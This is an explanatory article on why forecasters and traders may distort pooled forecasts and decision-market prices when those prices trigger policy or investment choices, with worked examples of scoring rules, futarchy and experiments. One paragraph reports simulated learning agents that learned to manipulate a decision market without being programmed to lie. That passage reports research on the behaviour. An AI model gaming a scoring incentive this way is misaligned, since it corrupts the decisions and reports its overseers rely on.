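# Manipulation Incentives When Pooled Forecasts Trigger Policy or Investment Decisions

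## Who gains by distorting a forecast that decides something?

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is or how large a quantity will be. Governments, companies and investors often combine several people's forecasts of the same event, hoping that the errors will partly cancel. The result is a pooled forecast, a single probability or estimate that may be an average, a median or a market price. Often it only informs people, but sometimes they have agreed in advance how it will lead to an action, such as ordering more vaccine or funding one project over another. A stated method for turning forecasts into an action, or into a chance of each action, is called a decision rule. The simplest kind is a trigger, which starts an action once the pooled forecast crosses a set level.

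A decision rule lets forecasters influence something they may care about. A forecaster's stake is whatever he gains or loses from the action, apart from any payment for accuracy. A disinterested forecaster has no stake and cares only about the payment. Manipulation means reporting or trading against one's own belief to change the decision or one's payment. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, give the example of a city that asks climate scientists how likely an extreme weather event is within five years, and uses their answers to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company may overstate the risk, while one who owns property that a nearby barrier would devalue may understate it.

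### What a false report costs

The standard way to pay for forecasts is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster can't expect to earn more by reporting something other than what he believes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that a flat fee of $5 meets this condition but gives nobody a reason to be accurate. A useful rule is strictly proper, meaning that the forecaster expects to earn less from any report other than his belief.

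The quadratic score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, is strictly proper. For a single probability, the penalty is the squared error (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A report of 18% receives a penalty of 0.82² = 0.6724 if the event happens and 0.18² = 0.0324 if it does not.

Now suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q. His average penalty, by his own lights, is

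q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) comes from the event's uncertainty, and no report can change it. The other term, (r − q)², is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting r while believing q worsens the forecaster's average score by exactly that amount.

Under a quadratic scoring rule, small lies cost a forecaster very little because the expected loss grows with the square of the distortion. If a perfect forecast earns $1,000 and a completely wrong one earns nothing, reporting a probability one percentage point away from the forecaster's true belief costs 10 cents on average, and reporting one eight points away costs $6.40.

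### The flood barrier

Suppose a city will build a barrier if five forecasters' mean probability of a severe storm surge reaches 20%. Four of them average 18.5%, and the fifth believes the probability is 18%. If he reports that, the mean is 18.4% and the city does not build.

To raise the mean to 20%, the five reports must add up to 100 points. The other four total 74, so he must report 26%, eight points above his belief. This lowers his expected pay by 0.0064 of the payment scale, or from $852.40 to $846.00 on the $1,000 scale. He gains by lying if the barrier is worth more than $6.40 to him. A contractor hoping to pour the concrete would have many thousands of dollars at stake.

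The example assumes that he knows what the others have reported. If he thought a report of 26% had only an even chance of tipping the decision, he would need a stake above $12.80. The example also assumes that the honest mean is close to the threshold. To move the mean of n forecasts by d, one person must move his own report by nd, at a cost of n²d². Here that is 25 × 0.016². Had the honest mean been 10%, he would have had to overstate his belief by fifty points, at an average cost of $250. The danger of manipulation is therefore greatest when honest opinion is already near the threshold.

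Adding forecasters makes manipulation more expensive for a lone manipulator. With twenty forecasters, closing the same 1.6-point gap would cost him $102.40, though the city would have to pay fifteen more people. Adding forecasters helps less when several of them want the same outcome. If two of the original five want the barrier, each needs to add only four points and loses $1.60.

The city could also raise the payment scale, so that any given lie loses the forecaster proportionally more money. But Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no finite budget can guarantee honest reports from people with stakes, as long as the decision responds to the forecasts at all. In their main setting, the action varies smoothly with the reports, as spending on barriers might. As an exaggeration gets smaller, the forecaster's gain from the changed decision shrinks in proportion to its size, but the expected loss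 in payment shrinks with the square of its size, so a small enough exaggeration always benefits the forecaster.

### Forecasts from market prices

A prediction market pools forecasts through trading. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes the standard "winner-take-all" contract, in which the buyer pays a price and receives $1 if and only if a stated event occurs. Observers usually read a price of 18 cents as a probability of 18%. A trader who believes the probability is 26% expects to gain eight cents on each contract he buys at that price, and his buying pushes the price up. Someone who believes it is 12% has a reason to sell. The price settles when nobody wants to push it further, although Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that the market's expectation may differ from those of individual participants.

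An ordinary market needs two people willing to take opposite sides of the same bet. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2007), describes the market scoring rule, which removes this need. A sponsor posts an opening forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast with their own and receive the score it earns, provided they pay the previous forecaster's score. Each trader therefore gains or loses the difference between the two scores. Suppose the market uses the quadratic score on the $1,000 scale and opens at 10%. Ana moves the forecast to 15%, and then Ben moves it to 18%. If the event happens, Ana receives $87.50 and Ben receives $50.10. If it does not, Ana pays $12.50 and Ben pays $9.90. The sponsor's bill depends only on the opening and closing forecasts, however many people trade in between, and in this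 example it cannot exceed $810.

The incentive to be honest applies to each trade separately. Chen and colleagues note that someone who can trade repeatedly may do better by first misleading the others and then correcting the error. Basing a decision on the closing forecast adds another weakness, because the last trader alone sets that forecast. If the city built its barrier whenever the closing forecast reached 20%, a last trader who believed the probability was 18% could leave it at 20% for an expected loss of 40 cents, compared with $6.40 when the city averages five reports. Given more time, other traders with enough knowledge and money might push the forecast back.

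### Three problems that people often confuse

The fifth forecaster lies because he has a stake in the action. This is the most familiar problem, and it can arise even when the scoring has no fault. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, gives an example in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a prediction market on the severity of the coming flu season and uses the price to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine maker could earn money in the market by trading on what it knows, but it could earn more by driving the forecast up to increase vaccine sales. Payments that offset the stake are one possible remedy.

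When a decision maker asks what would follow from each of several options but can score only the forecasts about the option chosen, even a forecaster with no stake in the decision may gain by steering the choice towards the option on which he expects to earn the most. This incentive comes from the scoring, so excluding everyone with a stake in the decision would not remove it.

The remaining problem is that a forecast can change the event it predicts. The flood-barrier example avoids this only because the city asks about the height of the storm surge, which a barrier does not affect. Had the city asked how likely the town was to flood, there might have been no right answer. If the chance is 25% without a barrier and 1% with one, a pooled forecast of 25% causes the city to build, which lowers the chance to 1%, while a pooled forecast of 1% leaves the town unprotected, with a chance of 25%.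 *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a starker case from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, social distancing is brought in and prevents them, while any lower forecast lets them happen. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts.

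A forecast can also make itself true, and several different forecasts may then be correct. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's assumptions about how readers respond, if the newspaper prints 10%, 60% or 90%, that figure becomes the true probability. With a quadratic penalty, printing 10% gives the forecaster an average penalty of 0.09. Printing 100% raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and gives an average penalty of 0.054, the lowest available. A forecaster who cares only about his score therefore does best by declaring the run certain, even though that forecast is inaccurate.

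Elections may work in a similar way, since donors and journalists watch the odds. The strength of this effect is unclear. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that the same people also respond to polls, debates and party data, which makes the effect of market prices hard to isolate. Favorable odds could also hurt a candidate who looks certain to win, if supporters stay home.

These problems are easy to confuse because in all of them a forecaster's report affects more than his reputation for accuracy. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda on market-like mechanisms, treats the scoring flaw and self-influencing forecasts as separate lines of work. The separation matters in practice because fixing one problem can expose another. Boeken and colleagues show that the Covid puzzle disappears if the forecaster gives conditional forecasts of what will happen if a given action is taken. "Many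 infections without distancing, few with it" can be true whatever the government then does. But the government will choose only one of the two options and can check only the forecast for that option, which is the situation in which the scoring flaw appears.

### Where pooled forecasts decide, and an early quarrel

Formal triggers are still uncommon. The clearest current cases are organisations that run on blockchains, where members hold tokens and software carries out collective decisions. In October 2026 the investment firm Galaxy, in *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, counted 22 that used decision markets to govern a combined $50.5 million. A decision market is a set of markets, one for each possible action, whose prices determine or inform the choice between them. Companies have tried similar markets. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe markets at GE Energy in 2005 and 2006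 in which employees traded on new technology ideas, and the company awarded research funding to the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days. An employee whose own idea was in the running would have had an obvious stake in the price. More often, officials rely heavily on a pooled forecast but are free in principle to depart from it, as when finance ministries build budgets on official growth forecasts or funding agencies rank proposals by a panel's average marks.

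The danger drew wide public attention in 2003, in a dispute over the Policy Analysis Market, a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. According to *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, by Hanson, who worked on the project, traders would have forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern nations, and how those would respond to US policy, such as moving troops out of Saudi Arabia. On 28 July 2003 Senators Byron Dorgan and Ron Wyden denounced it as a market in terrorism. In a letter quoted in Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD’s Terrorism Futures Market* (2003), they wrote that it appeared to encourage terrorists to take part, "either to profit from their terrorist activities or to bet against them" and so mislead US intelligence. In *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003), a letter to the Washington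 Post, Dorgan again objected that the market "invited manipulation".

Hanson says the senators' claim that people could have bet on individual attacks is false, but the claim had some basis. A Defense Department report to Congress that May had described a contract paying $1 if an attack took place, and the project's website showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat as a sample item.

The fear that terrorists would profit looks weak, because the organisers limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. The fear of deception is harder to dismiss, because someone trying to mislead an intelligence service does not need to win his bets. The organisers had budgeted $50,000 to subsidise trading across about 100 basic markets, or about $500 each, so shifting a price would probably have been cheap, although the betting limit might have forced a manipulator to open several accounts. However, nothing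 in Hanson's account ties a military or diplomatic action to a price; the market would have informed officials without triggering a decision. His colleagues had also begun laboratory experiments on price manipulation at the very start, because so many people had already raised the concern. The secretary of defense cancelled the programme the morning after the senators spoke, about five weeks before the first hundred testers were due to begin trading with $100 each.

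## Why can scoring only the chosen option reward a lie?

To compare policies when a government can adopt only one, Robin Hanson proposed letting people bet on the results of each and cancelling the bets about any policy not adopted. His short essay *Policy Markets*, posted in April 1996, used the coming US presidential election as an example. Some bets on whether the country would go to war would stand only if Bill Clinton won, and others only if he lost. The gap between the two prices would show whether traders thought his re-election made war more or less likely.

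The name "decision markets" came later. In *Decision Markets* (1999), the slides for a university talk, Hanson suggested using them for gun control, school vouchers and the choice of a chief executive. He writes in *My Best Idea* (2026) that organisations have begun to try them only in the last few years.

Hanson also found a way to cancel bets without any paperwork. Suppose a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. It sells traders a pair of coupons for $1. One is worth $1 if the company invests in solar, and the other is worth $1 if it invests in wind. A trader who buys a pair can spend his solar coupon on contracts that pay $1 if the company invests in solar and makes a profit. If each contract costs two thirds of a solar coupon, the price implies a two-thirds chance of profit if the company chooses solar. If the company chooses wind, his solar contracts become worthless, but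 his wind coupon pays $1 and he gets his money back. The solar market is then a voided branch, a market whose trades all end in refunds because nobody took the action.

Refunds can make lying profitable, even though each market uses a proper scoring rule and one might expect honest forecasts in both. The refunds seem fair because nobody can find out whether a solar farm that the company never built would have made money. In his 1999 slides, Hanson warned about poorly measured outcomes, traders' aversion to risk and uncertainty about when the decision would come, but not about this incentive to lie.

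### The solar and wind lie

Chen and colleagues show how the energy company's markets can go wrong. The company will invest in whichever option has the higher forecast chance of profit. One disinterested expert trades last, so his report determines which option the company chooses.

| | Market's forecast | Expert's belief | Honest report | Profitable lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar makes a profit | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
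| Wind makes a profit | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Company invests in | | | wind | solar |
| Expert expects to earn | | | 0 | 2/9 |

The expert knows that the market is far too optimistic about solar. If he corrects that price and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind and voids the solar market, so he earns nothing for the only correction he had to offer. He also earns nothing for the wind forecast because he did not improve it.

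Now suppose he corrects the solar price but also claims that wind has no chance of profit. The company chooses solar and scores him on his correction. Under the version of the quadratic score that Chen and colleagues use, he gains 2/3 of a point if solar makes a loss and loses 2/3 if it makes a profit. He thinks a loss is twice as likely as a profit, so his expected score is (2/3 × 2/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = 2/9 of a point.

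The company chooses solar, which the expert thinks has a one-in-three chance of profit, over wind, which he thinks has a two-in-five chance. Because the company didn't choose wind, nobody will ever test what he said about it. Anyone who later reviews his scored forecasts will find only the honest one about solar.

Unlike the exaggeration in the flood-barrier example, a lie about the rejected option costs nothing, however large it is. Under the quadratic score, a trader who corrects a price expects to gain in proportion to the square of the error, but only if the company picks that option. He therefore wants the company to pick the option the market has most badly mispriced, which may not be the best one.

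### Why changing the score does not solve it

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010, starting with a decision maker who consults a single expert. They proved that no deterministic decision rule, meaning one without randomness, can make honesty strictly best for every option. Suppose the company takes the option with the higher forecast, and the expert believes one option has a 60% chance of success and the other 40%. If he reports 60% and 30%, the company makes the same choice, scores the same 60% forecast and pays him the same amount, so he gains nothing by telling the truth about the rejected option.

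This result may not matter much in practice. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, point out that a decision maker may not care about errors in the forecasts for rejected options, as long as the forecast for the chosen option is truthful.

Othman and Sandholm also show that when the decision maker takes the option with the highest forecast chance of success, no symmetric score gives even a lone expert a reason to be honest. A symmetric score, such as the quadratic score, treats success and failure alike. In the flood-barrier example, no report could change q(1 − q), the part of the average penalty that came from the event's own uncertainty. Here a report can, because it can change which event the company scores.

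Suppose the expert believes that one project has a 40% chance of success and another 10%. If he reports this, the company takes the first project and his average penalty is 0.24. If he claims that the first project is hopeless, the company takes the second and his average penalty falls to 0.09. On the $1,000 scale, he earns $150 more on average by steering the company to the worse project, because he is more certain that it will fail. Preventing this requires expected pay that rises with the chosen project's chance of success, which an asymmetric score can provide for a single expert.

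Even then, if the same scoring rule applies to every option, honesty is always the expert's best choice only if the company switches between options exactly when their forecast chances are equal. Many sensible decision rules break this condition. A company might keep its present supplier unless a rival's chance of delivering on time is at least ten points higher. An expert who believes the chances are 60% for the present supplier and 69% for the rival would then report 70% for the rival. The one-point lie barely lowers his expected score for that forecast, and it gets him scored on the supplier more likely to deliver on time.

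### A lie that later traders leave alone

A score that gives a lone expert no reason to lie can still reward lying in a market, because the amount each trader pays for the previous forecast depends on which option the company picks. A trader can therefore gain by steering the company towards an option that the previous trader forecast poorly.

Othman and Sandholm give an example in which two options have true chances of success of 0.8 and 0.75, but the market opens at 0.8 and 0.2. An honest trader would raise the second price to 0.75, but the company would still choose the first option, and he would earn nothing because he had not changed its price. If he raises the second price to 0.81, the company chooses that option and pays him for moving its price much closer to the truth. With a penalty of half the squared error, he expects to gain (0.55² − 0.06²)/2, or about 0.15.

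Chen and Kash, who retell the example with an opening price of 0.3, call this manipulation "safe" because the trader gets a refund if the company picks the first option and expects a profit if it picks the second. Pushing wind's price to zero is reckless unless the liar trades last. Another trader could raise the price back to 2/5, making the company choose wind, and expect to earn 0.32 at the liar's expense.

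A later trader with the same beliefs can see that 0.81 is too high for the worse option, but he earns nothing by correcting it fully. If he lowers the price to 0.75, the company switches to the better option and refunds his trade. He can profit from the error only if the worse option stays ahead, for instance if he trims its price to just above 0.80.

Chen and Kash suggest two ways a market might escape. First, a trader who is convinced that the final prices will be right whatever he does has no reason to steer the decision, so he does best by being honest. But the example gives traders grounds to doubt that. Second, a trader with slightly different beliefs, say 0.79 and 0.74, might arrive and have a reason to move at least one price. This would get prices moving again but wouldn't necessarily fix the decision. If he traded last, he would still earn more by keeping the second option ahead,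 because its price contains the larger error.

### How much damage the score allows

Since no score removes the incentive from such a market, Othman and Sandholm looked for pricing rules that would weaken it, and the choice of rule makes a large difference. Under the quadratic score, a trader can expect to profit from overpricing an option whenever its true chance of success is closer to the price needed to put it ahead than to its old price. If two options open at 0.8 and 0.2, a trader can expect to profit from pushing the second past the first whenever the second's true chance is above 50%. The company could then choose an option that is almost 30 percentage points less likely to succeed.

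The logarithmic market scoring rule, the best-known design for an automated market, can do worse. It pays in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of the actual outcome's new price to its old price. If an option opens at a price close to zero and then succeeds, the sponsor's loss has no upper limit.

The sponsor of an ordinary market can avoid this by opening at 50%, which caps the loss at about 0.69 times the payment scale. But a decision market has a reason to open lower, because an option that opened at 50% and attracted no traders would rank above every option that traders had priced at 40%. A very low opening price greatly strengthens the incentive to lie. If the second option opened at 0.01%, a trader who gave it only a 20% chance of success would expect to profit by pushing its price above 80%.

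Penalizing overstatement more heavily at high probabilities can make a scoring rule harder to manipulate. One such rule, which is also proper, gives a score of 4r³ − 3r⁴ if the option succeeds and −3r⁴ if it fails, where r is the reported chance. With opening prices of 0.8 and 0.2, overpricing the second option is profitable only if its true chance exceeds about 61%, so the company risks losing nineteen points instead of thirty.

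Although this score is an improvement, it would give traders little reason to study options that looked unpromising. Correcting a price from 10% to 20% pays about one thirtieth as much as correcting one from 70% to 80%, whereas the quadratic score pays the same for both. According to Chen and Kash, Othman and Sandholm's own rules likewise reduce the incentive to manipulate without eliminating it.

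In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson doubts that this problem matters much in practice. The essay is about futarchy, his proposal to adopt the policies that decision markets predict will best serve an agreed measure of welfare. He accepts that a single trader, or traders acting as a "coordinating cabal", could distort the choice, but he finds the problem hard to take seriously when many traders compete.

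His argument works well against someone who underprices the better option, because rivals can profit by buying it. It works against someone who overprices the worse option only if some traders have already bet on the better one. Suppose a trader had earlier raised the first option's price from 0.5 to 0.8. That trader would lose the expected profit if the company chose the second option, so he would try to keep the first option's price higher. But he would have the same reason to do this if the first option were worse.

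### What people did with two urns

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested the theory on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two urns each held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. A computer played the decision maker, whose goal was to draw a black ball. The traders knew each urn's contents and traded for eight rounds in two markets, one for each urn. In about half of the cases, the opening prices meant that a trader could expect to earn more if the computer drew from the worse urn.

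The researchers made manipulation as easy as they could. They turned away nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen showed the expected payout in each market. Where manipulation could be profitable, it earned on average five times as much as being honest.

In the first experiment, each person traded alone under one of four decision rules. The table shows how often the worse urn ended with the higher price, and how often the computer's rule led to the wrong choice.

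| How the computer chose | Traders | Worse urn priced higher | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | none to make |
| Picked an urn at random | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Favoured the higher price, with some randomness | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

People did manipulate when they traded alone. When lying could pay, the errors in the two prices added up to about 33 points if the computer drew from both urns, and nearly six points more if prices influenced its choice. When lying could not pay, the decision rule made no significant difference. The effect was small compared with the mistakes people made when they had no reason to lie. Teschner and colleagues attribute it to a select group of participants, so most people seem to have passed up the extra money.

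Adding randomness did not reduce the manipulation, and it made the computer choose the wrong urn far more often. The researchers concluded that a decision maker in this setting would do better to simply follow the higher price.

In the second experiment, traders worked in pairs, with 92 people under the random rule and 94 under the rule that always chose the urn with the higher price. Anyone who pushed down the price of the better urn now risked having their partner push it back up and collect the profit. The manipulation seemed to disappear. In the cases where lying could be profitable, the combined pricing error was 0.6 points lower when prices determined the choice than when chance did.

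Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but their data can't establish that. The standard error on the 0.6-point difference is 5.0 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from ten points fewer to nine points more. That range includes the six-point effect found among lone traders. The second experiment had only 283 pairs of markets in which lying could be profitable, compared with 1,548 in the first, and the researchers acknowledge the loss of statistical power. A second trader may well discourage manipulation, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed any that remained.

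The design also differs from real markets in ways that could make manipulation either less or more likely in practice. Real traders rarely know the true chances, and they aren't shown which market would pay more. Teschner and colleagues, who knew exactly how to manipulate the markets, admit that they were tempted to trade honestly in their own trial runs. On the other hand, their participants earned about $2.50 each for roughly 15 minutes' work, too little to justify much study of the rules. The researchers accept that larger rewards or longer practice could change the result. They also observe that manipulation "happens at the margin, not on the average", so one skilled trader may be enough to manipulate a market.

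They cite the American Civics Exchange, which ran markets on political outcomes and awarded monthly prizes based on prices at a fixed deadline. In the first month, traders pushed prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to an unannounced closing time. Its traders had found the same advantage as the expert who trades last in the solar and wind example, although the exchange was not running decision markets.

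Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents, which can practise for much longer than people in a short experiment. The agents received private clues about two urns, reported in turn and adjusted their reports to earn higher scores. When the option with the highest forecast was always chosen, they learned to manipulate without being programmed to lie. Under a random rule with suitably adjusted payments, they quickly learned to report accurately. Decisions were often surprisingly good even with the manipulation.

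## Do forecasts conditional on a choice show what the choice would cause?

Refunds can make conditional forecasts misleading even when every trader is honest. Traders get their money back if no one takes the action, so their prices reflect only the circumstances in which someone does, and those may be unusually good or bad. Decision selection bias is the difference between the outcome expected when someone happens to choose an action and the outcome that choosing it would cause.

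Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates the problem with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. To use made-up numbers, suppose the board knows whether the company faces a good year or a bad one, while traders think the two are equally likely.

| Value of a share | If the board dismisses him | If the board keeps him |
|---|---|---|
| Bad year | $60 | $50 |
| Good year | $100 | $105 |
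| Average of the two | $80 | $77.50 |
| Market price | $60 | $105 |

The board will dismiss the CEO in a bad year and keep him in a good one. Traders can work this out, so their price for the shares if he is dismissed reflects a bad year, and their price if he is kept reflects a good one. Anyone who took the difference between the two prices as the effect of dismissing him would conclude that it lowers the value of a share by $45, although the traders' own information implies that it would raise it by $2.50 on average.

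Hanson designed his own version as a worst case and writes that the problem is rare overall. He had already listed the problem in *Conditional Markets*, his slides for a 2002 talk. Others later reached the same point independently. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, posted in 2015 under the name Anders_H, used the example of a US presidential election to argue that futarchy could lead a society to the wrong decision.

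*Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compares conditional prices to observational studies, which can show that two things are correlated without showing that one causes the other. At the time, the market price implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and related markets implied a 5.4% chance if it did not. A no-fly zone could raise the danger by bringing NATO and Russian aircraft into combat. But declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might provoke a launch in other ways, so the same gap could appear even if the zone itself were harmless.

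### Two coins and a test with real traders

Dynomight's *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025) uses two coins to argue that this problem remains even when prices make the decision and no board with private knowledge is involved. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. An organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 on each of its contracts if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. If he had to choose without learning more, a contract on A would be worth 60 cents and one on B 59 cents.

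Now suppose everyone learns what B is before the market closes. If it is the heads coin, its price rises to $1 and the organiser flips it. If it is the tails coin, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and B's buyers get refunds. Someone who pays 90 cents for B before the news therefore gains 10 cents if it is the heads coin and loses nothing otherwise. Competition among buyers should push the early price towards $1. A trader who sold at 90 cents to "correct" the price would lose money whenever the organiser flipped B.

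Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) allows for the organiser sometimes flipping the wrong coin. If this happens 10% of the time, whichever kind of coin B is, then B is a heads coin and the organiser flips it in 53.1% of cases, and B is a tails coin and he flips it in 4.1%. The fair early price is then 53.1/57.2, or about 93 cents. It falls to 59 cents only if he is wrong half the time, because his choice then doesn't depend on which kind of coin B is.

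Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned the thought experiment into a real market. He gave the odds for both coins in the rules and promised to reveal what kind of coin B was 24 hours before trading closed. According to *Experiments with Futarchy*, an article from the site's newsletter, B's price quickly rose to about 90%. Another user set up derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but it remained.

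This test used a single market, with no comparison market in which B's nature stayed secret. Still, it is hard to see why else traders would have priced a coin with a 59% chance of heads at 90%. The test did not produce a bad decision, because the price was accurate by the time trading closed. Waiting for the news is a good policy, since it gives heads 83.6% of the time, compared with 60% for always flipping A. The harm would come from acting on the early price and flipping B without waiting for the news.

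The newsletter argues that the case is artificial because it requires known odds, information revealed before the decision, and a market that alone determines the choice. The article compares the problem to gerrymandering, which people should guard against without giving up on elections. Real decisions rarely come with known odds, but the other two conditions are more common. News often arrives while an organisation is deciding, and futarchy proposes letting market prices determine the choice.

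### Price, then information, then decision

Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't make the price equal the coin's worth when flipped blind, as long as a low final price cancels the bets. A second trader might agree that B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, but think that otherwise it is a fair coin. He values a blind flip of B at 79.5 cents, while the first trader values it at 59 cents. Yet both expect the organiser to flip B only if it is the heads coin, so they will pay the same for a contract. No payout can reveal their disagreement, because it concerns flips that will never take place.

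The theorem concerns whether prices are accurate, but a decision maker may need only the right ranking. Nate Soares, a researcher who commented on the essay, argued that the ranking should still be right. He reasoned that a trader can rely on others to discover a coin's true nature only if his own purchase doesn't determine whether that coin is chosen. Suppose he accidentally pushes a coin's price high enough for it to be chosen five minutes before closing, while believing that it will probably land tails. He should sell, since he learns nothing new from the high price. Soares concluded that prices may be wrong for options that look unlikely to win, but that nobody should push an option into first place unless he thinks it belongs there. Dynomight agreed that someone who knows he is the final bidder should bid what he believes, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last moment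 to trade.

Dynomight's second version of the coin case answers Soares. Each day the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, he closes the market and flips the coin with the higher price. If it is 2, he reveals what B is. Otherwise, nothing happens.

The market is equally likely to close before or after the revelation. Someone who buys B and expects its price to stay ahead of A's therefore has a 50% chance of a blind flip, a 29.5% chance of a guaranteed win and a 20.5% chance of a refund. The fair price is 59/79.5, or about 74 cents. Traders will bid B well above A even though they know a blind flip of B is worth less, because the chance of good news makes up for it. If the market then closes before the revelation, the organiser flips the worse coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but he would also have chosen B over a coin that landed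 heads 73% of the time.

Hanson accepts both results. He agrees that the prices are far above 59 cents and that it would be a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of them. He answers that in both cases traders set a price, information arrives, and someone then uses that information to decide. If no information arrives between the price and the decision, there is no bias. Dynomight thinks people should run more conditional markets, provided they treat the prices with the same caution as observational statistics. How easily a real organisation can avoid this sequence remains in dispute.

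Hanson suggests letting people who share the decision maker's information trade in the market, or publishing that information. In the chief executive example, traders who knew that a bad year was coming would factor it into the prices for both choices, and dismissal would correctly be priced $10 higher. He also suggests announcing the decision just before making it, so that traders need not fear that later news will affect it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that the organisation should measure prices over a short, known period and pay more for information just before it, to draw out whatever traders have been holding back.

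These steps work less well if nobody knows when the decision will come. Hanson proposes holding a new market before each possible decision time, with "wait to decide later" as a third option. If waiting were free and B's nature were certain to be revealed, a contract on waiting would be worth 83.6 cents, so the prices would correctly favour waiting. But an organisation can't always foresee its decision times. A bank facing a run, for example, might have to act within the hour, on news that arrived after traders last set their prices.

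Hanson's remaining suggestion is to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted. Skipping a change that looked good does less harm than making one that looked bad. He expects this to give sound estimates of what happens without a proposal, but concedes that estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

Even the first half of this seems too hopeful. A reader raised the problem by asking whether the bets would have to depend on the decision being random. Suppose the market would accept 50 proposals out of 100. The organisation would reject two or three of those at random and the other 50 in the ordinary way, so the price conditional on rejection would still mostly reflect the ordinary rejections. Dynomight's 2022 essay avoids this by rolling a 20-sided die to determine whether a coin flip will make the decision, and letting the bets stand only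 if it will.

### Can traders create the bias by themselves?

In the coin cases, the news comes from outside the market. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders' shared expectations are enough to make a conditional forecast differ from the choice's actual effect. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would slightly reduce national welfare. But if traders think a market would approve such an extravagant project only when the economy is strong, they will expect higher welfare after approval than after rejection.

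Suppose welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad, and that both are equally likely. If the chance of approval is 60% in good times and 40% in bad, approval is a sign of good times. Before counting any effect of the bull statue itself, expected welfare is 80 after approval and 70 after rejection. The statue could therefore reduce welfare by almost ten points, and the forecast for approval would still be higher. In the same way, a market might reject a useful economic stimulus because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. According to the article, the bias is worst when traders are most unsure about the economy, which is also when pooling their knowledge would be most valuable.

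The argument's weak point is that the 60% and 40% are assumptions in the article's model, not derived from how people trade. If everyone can see just before the decision that approval has the higher price, then approval is certain whether times are good or bad, so it no longer gives any information about the economy. News of a strong economy should also raise both prices, since the economy would be strong with or without a statue.

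The article replies that traders with private news would rather not tie up money in a market that will end in refunds. If they all expect approval in good times, a trader with good news can put all his money into the approval market, which makes the expectation come true. That could happen, but the article doesn't show that it would be common. It also argues that nobody could profit by betting on the statue's true effect, because that would mean selling contracts that pay out mostly in good times.

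The article's evidence, which it describes as circumstantial, comes from markets at Ford on whether customers would want a new car feature if the company tested it. Prices for the less popular features were much too high. According to the article, traders may have taken a decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit. But under decision selection bias, prices should have been accurate for the features Ford did test, and those features did worse than their prices implied. Some features never reached customers, which makes the results even harder to interpret.

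It also concedes that futarchy may suit organisations that run on blockchains. The value of their tokens depends largely on confidence, so a proposal that signals confidence may cause that value to rise.

### How someone could exploit an honest price

The bias can arise without manipulation, since nobody in Bailey's market had to trade against his own belief. A trader can believe that B has a 59% chance of landing heads if flipped blind and still pay 90 cents for it in good faith. Catching liars or excluding people with a stake would not change the price. An outsider also could not tell from the price alone whether honest traders or a manipulator had pushed it up.

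Someone with a stake can still exploit the bias by choosing what to propose and when. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes a hypothetical $600,000 growth campaign that might include a joint promotion with a major cryptocurrency exchange. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the promotion and $100,000 without it. The promotion has a 20% chance of happening, so the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But if traders expect approval only when the promotion is confirmed, they will price approval as a gain of $600,000. The proposer therefore has a reason to leave the details open until trading has started, and loses little if the proposal fails.

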